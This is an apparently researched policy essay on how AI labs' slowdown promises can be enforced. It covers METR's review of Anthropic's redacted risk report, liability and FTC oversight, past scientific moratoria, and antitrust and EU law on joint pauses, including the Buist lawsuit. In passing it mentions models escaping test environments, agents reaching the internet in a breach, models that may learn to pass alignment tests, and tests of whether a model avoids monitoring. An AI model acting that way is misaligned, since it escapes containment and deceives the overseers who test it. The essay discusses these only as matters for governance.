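METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed about some of this. Some acceleration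 seems likely, but an exact doubling is much less certain.

METR's findings about Anthropic's own risk reports matter more for holding a company to its word than the exact figure does. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubts about it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

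In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a threshold for research acceleration. Nobody outside the company could have made METR's case nearly as well without access to the private report.

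In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access, which is some evidence that the company tolerates unwelcome findings.

### Does the access match the promise?

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice. He thinks the need to protect intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying, even for a company with nothing else to hide. He doesn't accuse either company of bad faith.

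The November assessment partly supports his view. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also declined, in a few cases, to provide information it thought too sensitive. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, including the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for the unredacted version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

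McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because, if METR is right about the speed-up, publishing its causes could bring more competitors close to the frontier, which is dangerous in most of the racing models. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the redacted text. Security is another legitimate worry. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

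Whether the newer terms are much better will depend on how Anthropic uses them. It can no longer remove whatever it likes, but the exception for model architecture could still cover some of what makes its research fast.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because an auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules, and no such rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the alignment tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. An embedded evaluator can check fairly well whether a training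 run stopped on a given date, but it is much harder to check whether the model is safe enough to restart the run.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, apart from free use of their models, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It depends on the companies mainly for access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't restore METR's access.

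### Staff and customers

Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else, and a company can't easily replace its best researchers. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost a prominent researcher by breaking the promise, but it dissolved the team anyway.

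Staff can enforce a promise this way only if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Piper reported on it. Owning shares also gives employees a reason not to press for a delay, since they lose money if it hurts the company.

Customers have less information. They can compare prices and see whether a model does their work well, but they can't see how much time a developer spent on safety before training it. Amodei says customers sometimes push rivals to copy a good practice. If so, this seems most likely for practices that protect customers directly, such as better security. A customer who leaves a slow developer for a faster one gets a better product and bears almost none of the added risk.

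### Corporate structure and investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. Such a trust could in principle replace directors who abandon a safety promise. Anthropic's has used its powers sparingly so far. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so.

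OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power may achieve little when staff and investors oppose its use. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A board that ordered a long and costly pause could meet the same resistance, although this dispute was not over a pause.

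Since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic has also answered to public shareholders, who can sue over false statements that mislead them, including those in a chief executive's essay. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its delays accurately, but no reason to delay. Investors who think a pause will cost them money will press for a shorter one. The public benefit form gives directors a legal defence for putting safety ahead of profit. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, shareholders of a listed benefit corporation can sue to make directors consider the public purpose if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. Courts give directors a lot of room in such cases, so the law is much more useful for protecting a board that wants to slow down than for forcing a reluctant board to do so.

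### Liability and deceptive claims

A developer whose model injures somebody may have to pay damages if it failed to take reasonable care. A published safety policy can help the victim's case by showing which precautions the company thought necessary. Amodei wants to preserve this liability even for companies that comply with a future AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone isn't enough, because it doesn't give developers the right incentives.

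Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, partly because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would rationally take into account only a tenth of the harm. After the worst disasters, there might also be no court left to hear the case. Liability gives companies a much better reason to prevent ordinary accidents, such as break-ins by models being tested, and some of the same precautions would help prevent catastrophes.

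Consumer-protection law applies more directly to the promise itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

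Deception law works best for statements of present fact. If a developer says that outsiders test every model before release when they don't, the claim is false. A promise to slow down in future is harder to enforce, because a company that openly changes its policy hasn't deceived anyone, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to people buying a chatbot subscription. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a framework for that law separate from its own policy.

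On 30 September, an official confirmed an FTC inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, including the kind that Anthropic was free to keep from METR, though an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

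### Two scientific moratoria

Scientists have twice stopped promising but dangerous research by agreement. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Berg later recalled that everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. In 1976, the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. The risks turned out to be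 much smaller than feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years.

The second moratorium concerned bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 leading researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such work. They extended the pause to a year, ending it after several governments had reviewed their rules, though researchers with U.S. funding had to wait a little longer. The dispute continued, and in October 2014 the U.S. government stopped funding some experiments of this kind until December 2017.

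Both moratoria covered a short list of experiments that any specialist could recognise. Few laboratories could do them, and the people who gave up the work had asked for the pause themselves. They also gave up rather little. Fouchier and Kawaoka, for example, had already done their main experiments and published them during the pause. Each moratorium also led to a review that could end it, and at Asilomar the scientists could agree on conditions for resuming the work, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

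Scientists' career incentives also helped. Biologists earned credit by publishing, so a secret experiment was worth little to them, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them to colleagues and to the public agencies that funded most of the research.

Frontier AI meets one of these conditions, since only a few laboratories lead the field, though many others are close behind. The other conditions are weak or missing. Developers don't agree on which training runs are dangerous or on what evidence would justify resuming them. A company can profit from a secret model by using it in its own research, so outsiders may never learn that the model exists. Embedded evaluators could partly make up for this if they reported such models. Frontier AI also has no equivalent yet of the public funder. The NIH could withhold grants from a university that broke its rules, but it had no such power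 over private biotechnology companies, which followed the rules voluntarily. Nearly all frontier AI developers are also private companies, funded by investors and customers who mostly want the next model.

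## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down

The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 and 2012 agreed to do so openly, and no competition authority objected. AI companies that signed a similar agreement could face lawsuits, because they sell competing products and a joint slowdown might leave their customers with worse ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law on such agreements, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to agreements that restrain trade unreasonably.

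The penalties for an unlawful agreement are severe. The Department of Justice can bring criminal charges, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though it normally reserves such charges for price fixing and similar schemes. The department and the FTC can also bring civil cases, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. State attorneys general can sue too, and a federal decision not to act doesn't bind them, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

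### Agreement or parallel conduct

A company that slows down alone doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals notice and slow down too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against regional telephone companies that had all stayed out of one another's territory, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so. Anthropic was free to postpone its pretraining run until January. If Google read Anthropic's announcement and independently decided to postpone a run, that would probably be lawful too. The law therefore allows rivals to respond independently to a believable commitment, as they do in the 2013 racing model.

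Courts can find an agreement between competitors even if it was made openly and never signed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to each other, holding it was enough that each knew the plan was for joint action and took part.

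The FTC can use a separate law to act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2004, the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, used a public call with investors to explain the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis accepted an order not to do it again.

It is hard to say when conditional promises amount to an agreement. In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement is closer to a policy position than to an offer, since it has no dates or terms. But if two rivals had answered that they would stop on the same condition, and all three had then stopped, a jury could easily have found an agreement. Felstead observes that the features that would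 make a joint pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an agreement exists. A joint promise vague enough to escape Section 1 would probably be too vague for rivals to rely on.

Embedded evaluators avoid this problem. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that they don't require competitors to coordinate, because each company can invite METR in separately. The legal position would change if METR carried one company's release plans to another, or if every company promised METR to stop whenever a rival's model failed a test. Competitors can conspire through a go-between, which antitrust lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

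### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a court has found an agreement, it has to choose a test for whether the agreement is legal. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, and the court won't consider the defendants' justifications. Price fixing is the standard example. The Supreme Court put agreements to limit output in the same class in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football.

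Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which has three stages. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant must then show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could have achieved this benefit with less harm to competition. Defendants win the great majority of these cases, usually at the first stage, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

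The legality of an agreement to slow down depends largely on whether the restraint is "naked" or "ancillary". A naked restraint stands alone, while an ancillary one serves a larger joint project and is reasonably necessary to it, as when two people form a business and promise not to compete with it. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement among AI companies to slow capability development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The first looks naked, and the firm doubts that any safety justification could save it if a court classified it that way.

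A court might still hesitate to apply the per se rule to a slowdown. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that judges sometimes decline to apply it when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when the product couldn't exist without cooperation, as with a sports league. Frontier AI fits the first exception better than the second, since developers have built their models without agreeing on how fast to do it.

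### Whether safety can justify a restraint

The most important case for AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would make bridges and buildings dangerous.

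The Supreme Court did not dispute that bad engineering kills people, but it rejected the safety argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. Under the rule of reason, a defendant may show that an agreement helps competition, for example by giving buyers better information, but may not argue that competition itself is harmful in its industry. The simplest case for pacing is that competition in frontier AI is harmful, which is the kind of argument the rule excludes.

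Under *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a worthy cause and a short duration probably wouldn't protect AI companies that agreed to stop training for six months. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at rates paid by the city, refused to take new cases until the rates rose. The city gave in within weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that poor defendants got better lawyers as a result of the boycott, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. It compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which applies even to a skilful driver who hurts nobody.

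Like the lawyers, AI companies could benefit financially from an agreement, though they might argue otherwise. If they all stopped training large models, they could save a great deal on computing while still selling the models they had. A judge would therefore have reason to be suspicious even if every chief executive were sincere.

The Court unanimously reaffirmed this line in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), refusing special treatment for restraints that serve social goals other than competition. There is a little authority on the other side. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court considered an agreement by MIT and the Ivy League universities not to outbid each other with financial aid, and told the trial judge to take account of the social benefit of spreading aid among more students who needed it. A trillion-dollar company would have difficulty using that reasoning,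 because the universities were charities and the court linked the benefit to wider choice for students.

Antitrust law also limits whose benefits count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a joint halt would cost AI customers $10 billion in lost improvements and prevent $100 billion of expected damage, including $5 billion to those customers. Customers' share is small here because most victims of a serious AI disaster would probably suffer as bystanders. Society would gain a net $90 billion from the halt, but a judge who compared only the effects on customers would find a net loss of $5 billion and rule the halt unlawful.

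### How antitrust lawyers disagree

According to the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. This is a clever answer to *Professional Engineers* because it treats safety as a benefit to competition. A catastrophe could destroy the market, and businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. But the engineers in that case could have made much the same argument about collapsing bridges. The argument is also much stronger for an agreement centred on real joint safety work than for a bare promise to slow down.

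John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the companies have created a legal problem for themselves by the way they describe their plans. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only later, if at all, at its motive. He thinks the companies could have emphasized developing safety protocols together and presented slower releases as merely a consequence. That advice is sound if the protocols are real, but the wording wouldn't protect the agreement if a judge concluded that the companies had added the protocols to disguise a slowdown.

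Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and formerly the antitrust division's second-ranking official, warns that the companies could also face charges of fixing quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. Competitors fix quality when they agree not to improve their products. A joint safety standard could become such an agreement if the companies treated it as a maximum. Alford thinks they want an exemption because none of them wants to slow down alone while its rivals don't. That motive is understandable, but it would help show in court that each company slowed down only because the others had agreed to.

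Other experts also disagree. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one unnamed contributor wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out weighing safety against competition. Another thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These positions are compatible if legitimate cooperation means work that leaves each company free to set its own pace.

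### When carmakers cooperated on pollution

American carmakers are the best example of what that second contributor fears. In 1955 they began sharing patents on devices to reduce air pollution, and presented this as cooperation for the public good. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to remove competition in developing and installing the devices. A company gained nothing by being first if its rivals got every invention for free and all had agreed to install it on the same date.

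The companies had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then fitted their own a year earlier than they had said they could. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting guilt. The consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on them. The case shows that the department was prepared to challenge such agreements, but a settlement sets no precedent, so it leaves open how a court would have ruled.

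The European Commission found a similar pattern in 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and on how much AdBlue cars would use. Each company could have cleaned exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market division.

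These carmakers delayed a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would delay the dangerous product, so the moral position is close to the opposite. The cases are legally similar because both involve competitors agreeing not to outdo each other in innovation. The Commission also told the carmakers that it did not object to some of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and shared work on dosing software. Companies could develop these together and still compete over how clean their cars were.

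### What the research-venture statute covers

Congress gave some protection to joint research in 1984, extended it to joint production in 1993, and extended it to standards bodies in 2004. The law is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It helps in two ways:

- Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, so the per se rule doesn't apply.
- If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much.

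The Act covers work such as experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings, so AI companies could use it for a joint laboratory that studies why models deceive their users. A plaintiff can still sue such a venture, win damages and ask a judge to stop the work.

The Act's exclusions matter more for an agreement to slow down. The Act generally doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing beyond what the venture needs. It also generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to keep a partner from misusing secrets. A promise by each company to stop its own training runs is such a restriction, so Holland & Knight is right to call the protection partial.

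The 2004 extension leaves a similar gap. It protects qualifying standards organisations, which must have open and balanced procedures, but ordinary antitrust law still applies to companies that take part in setting the standard. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor of AI models might count as a standards organisation. Even if it did, the AI companies would not share its protection.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

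**Sharing incident reports.** Suppose developers agree to tell each other when and how a model escapes from a test environment. Their agreement doesn't limit anyone's output, so the rule of reason applies and a court would almost certainly approve it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has had an information-sharing arrangement since 2025. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

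Sharing an incident report with a competitor becomes legally risky when the report also reveals commercial plans. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could safely have told Anthropic how its agents reached the internet. But OpenAI would have been unwise to add that it was therefore moving Astra's release to September, because a rival that knows this can compete less hard. Lawyers usually have a third party remove commercial details before the report goes out.

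Developers could jointly write a common safety test, for instance of whether a model tries to avoid monitoring, and each decide for itself how to respond to the results. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would probably cover joint work on the test. A court would apply the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, and could count as a benefit that buyers learn which models behave well.

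Two abuses could still make a common test illegal. The companies could design it so that a newcomer's models fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used code, and the Supreme Court let a lawsuit against it succeed. The companies could also agree not to make models any safer than the test requires, which would repeat what the German carmakers did.

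Under a **shared capability checkpoint**, developers would agree to hold back any model with a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks on its own, until it passes specified safety tests. This would limit output, but each company could work to meet the condition for release. A company with better safeguards could release its model sooner, so the companies would compete to make safe models. They could therefore credibly argue that the checkpoint is ancillary to a joint safety standard.

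The checkpoint is easier to defend if the test is objective, an outsider applies it, and a failure stops only the model that failed. The *Coordinated Pausing* proposal goes further, because one developer's failed test would also stop the others' work on similar models. Felstead considered a version in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. He thinks the auditor's independence gives the companies an arguable case for review under the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still suppress another's output. Even if a failure stopped only the model that failed, the companies would have to explain why each could not adopt the checkpoint alone. Their honest answer, that they would lose customers to less careful rivals, is uncomfortably close to the argument that the engineers lost.

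In a joint six-month halt, the developers would stop all training above some size on the same day and restart on the same day. No company could end its halt early by being safer, and no joint project would require the halt. Felstead thinks such an agreement risks condemnation under the per se rule, and under the existing cases a court would probably condemn it.

The companies could argue that training is research, that they would go on selling their existing models, and that no court has ruled on an agreement like this. These arguments might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but *Professional Engineers* would still be an obstacle. A general counsel who had read the cases would almost certainly advise against signing. The advice would change if a statute ordered the halt, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

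A longstanding promise in OpenAI's charter could raise a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly help a rival without the rival's consent. If the rival consented, the two companies would have an agreement under which one leaves the market.

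### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. The suit doesn't name Meta, which had declined to join a coordinated slowdown.

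The plaintiffs claim they are harmed because slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, as The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. Nor do they object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Conceding this does little to weaken their case, because the law generally protects joint lobbying anyway. Their central argument, which CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes, is the same as the principle in *Professional Engineers*, that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous.

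The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' same-day replies as acceptance. It uses Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver as evidence that they went ahead anyway. It also cites the employees' July letter, which mentioned the competitive pressure against slowing down alone, and a comment by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

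Lehane's comment is potentially the most damaging because it concerns actual contact between competitors. But the companies may have spent those weeks on common tests, which would probably be lawful. The plaintiffs have no internal documents to show otherwise, though they can demand some if the case survives the early motions.

The rest of the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Altman said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He had just mentioned safety requirements, so the phrase more naturally refers to safety checks than to a slower pace. Musk said research was unlikely to slow at all, and Hassabis pointed to his own plan for a standards body. None of them said how much anyone would slow down or when a slowdown would start. A court could find that four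 executives had praised the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

Even if the per se rule applies, the plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. The defendants released one frontier model after another that autumn, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Any loss would have to come from improvements that would otherwise have arrived sooner. That loss would be hard to prove and even harder to quantify. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less for six months, each subscriber would have lost $6, or $18 after damages are tripled. For ten million subscribers, that is $180 million. The companies could afford that, but a joint halt with a larger effect could lead to much larger damages, and any one defendant could be liable for the full amount.

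SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and have the claims against it decided in private arbitration instead of court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this in late October. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. The ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an agreement or whether any such agreement was illegal.

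Another group of subscribers sued Microsoft for allegedly forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a California federal judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. The alleged wrong was quite different from the one in Buist, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how Buist will end.

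Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. A government investigation might be worse, because it could last for years and require millions of pages of documents, according to Clubic. A company's lawyers will take that into account when its safety researchers ask to meet a rival's, even if a court would approve the meeting.

### European law

European Union law covers agreements that affect competition in the EU, wherever the companies are based, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on how it functions forbids agreements that restrict competition, and mentions limits on "technical development" by name. A joint halt to training would therefore be in difficulty from the start. Unlike the Sherman Act, however, the article contains a written exemption. An agreement qualifies if it meets four conditions:

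- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies for the exemption, and have to prove it if anyone challenges them. In 1999 the European Commission used the exemption to approve an agreement by manufacturers of over 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop making the least efficient ones. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines, and counted the environmental benefits even though they didn't go to individual buyers. An American court applying *Professional Engineers* would have had much more trouble approving the agreement on those grounds.

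The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers harmed by the agreement. Protection from a global catastrophe fits this condition well, since AI customers would be among the people protected. In the earlier example, a European regulator might count much more of the $100 billion than an American judge would.

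The companies would still need solid evidence of the benefit, and nobody can yet measure how much a six-month halt reduces the chance of catastrophe. They would also have to show that nothing less than a halt would be enough. A capability checkpoint would be easier to justify on this point. A regulator could also discount the benefit of a slowdown if it expected developers outside the agreement to build the same models a few months later. The Dutch competition authority used similar reasoning in 2013 when it rejected a plan by energy companies to close five old coal power stations early. It did not count lower carbon emissions as a benefit, because under the EU's emissions cap other polluters could use the permits that the closures released.

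Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their models in both Europe and the United States, so a European exemption alone wouldn't fully protect them. An agreement that satisfied the European Commission could still leave them liable for triple damages in California.

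## Proposed changes to competition law

Congress could remove the threat of triple damages in antitrust suits, as some AI executives want. Others want competition law to weaken the largest companies' hold on AI, which is close to the opposite of letting those companies cooperate. Another option, drawn from the racing models, is to let leading developers merge, but it gets much less attention.

### Five ways to permit coordination

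In a footnote to his September essay, which Holland & Knight quote, Amodei says some forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". However, no official can simply waive the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but customers and state attorneys general still could. Only Congress can bar their claims, either through a new law or through powers it has already given the President.

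| Route | Who grants it | What it could cover | Effect on private suits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Incident reports and joint tests, probably not pace | None, though a court may find it persuasive | Revision under way since February 2026 |
| Review letter | Justice Department (the FTC gives similar opinions) | One plan, described in advance | None | Usually months |
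| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | Whatever the law lists, including agreed delays | A defence, under the current bill | 20 months from guidance to law for cybersecurity |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President and Attorney General | A plan the national defence requires | A defence | About three months in 2020 |
| Government-chaired talks | Any willing agency | Discussion | None | Weeks |

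### Guidance and review letters

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" where the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One zone covered partners with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered research projects if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

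The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that they were still working on it in July. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

Restoring the old text would do little to help developers slow down together. The leading American developers would probably exceed the 20% limit together, and a court might treat their slowdown as illegal per se. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed a 25% limit for research collaborations, which they would almost certainly exceed too. New guidance would help more with information sharing. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier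 lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is considering guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

A company can describe a plan to the department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says these letters often take months. That is too slow when researchers at one company find a flaw that attackers could immediately exploit in another company's model. The delay is less of a problem for a capability checkpoint, which companies would have to plan well in advance anyway. The department can also work faster. During the pandemic in 2020, it promised answers within seven days of receiving the necessary information and quickly cleared a plan by medical suppliers to cooperate on protective equipment.

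### The safe-harbour bill

A safe harbour is a legal provision that shields specified conduct from liability if certain conditions are met. The most detailed safe harbour proposal for AI is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Nine representatives from both parties sponsored a House bill of the same name that day.

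The sponsors have promoted the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, begins with distillation and says Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. But the bill also exempts agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, which covers nearly every kind of slowdown. To qualify, an agreement must aim to reduce one of six kinds of risk, including loss of human control over AI and self-improvement that could lead to it.

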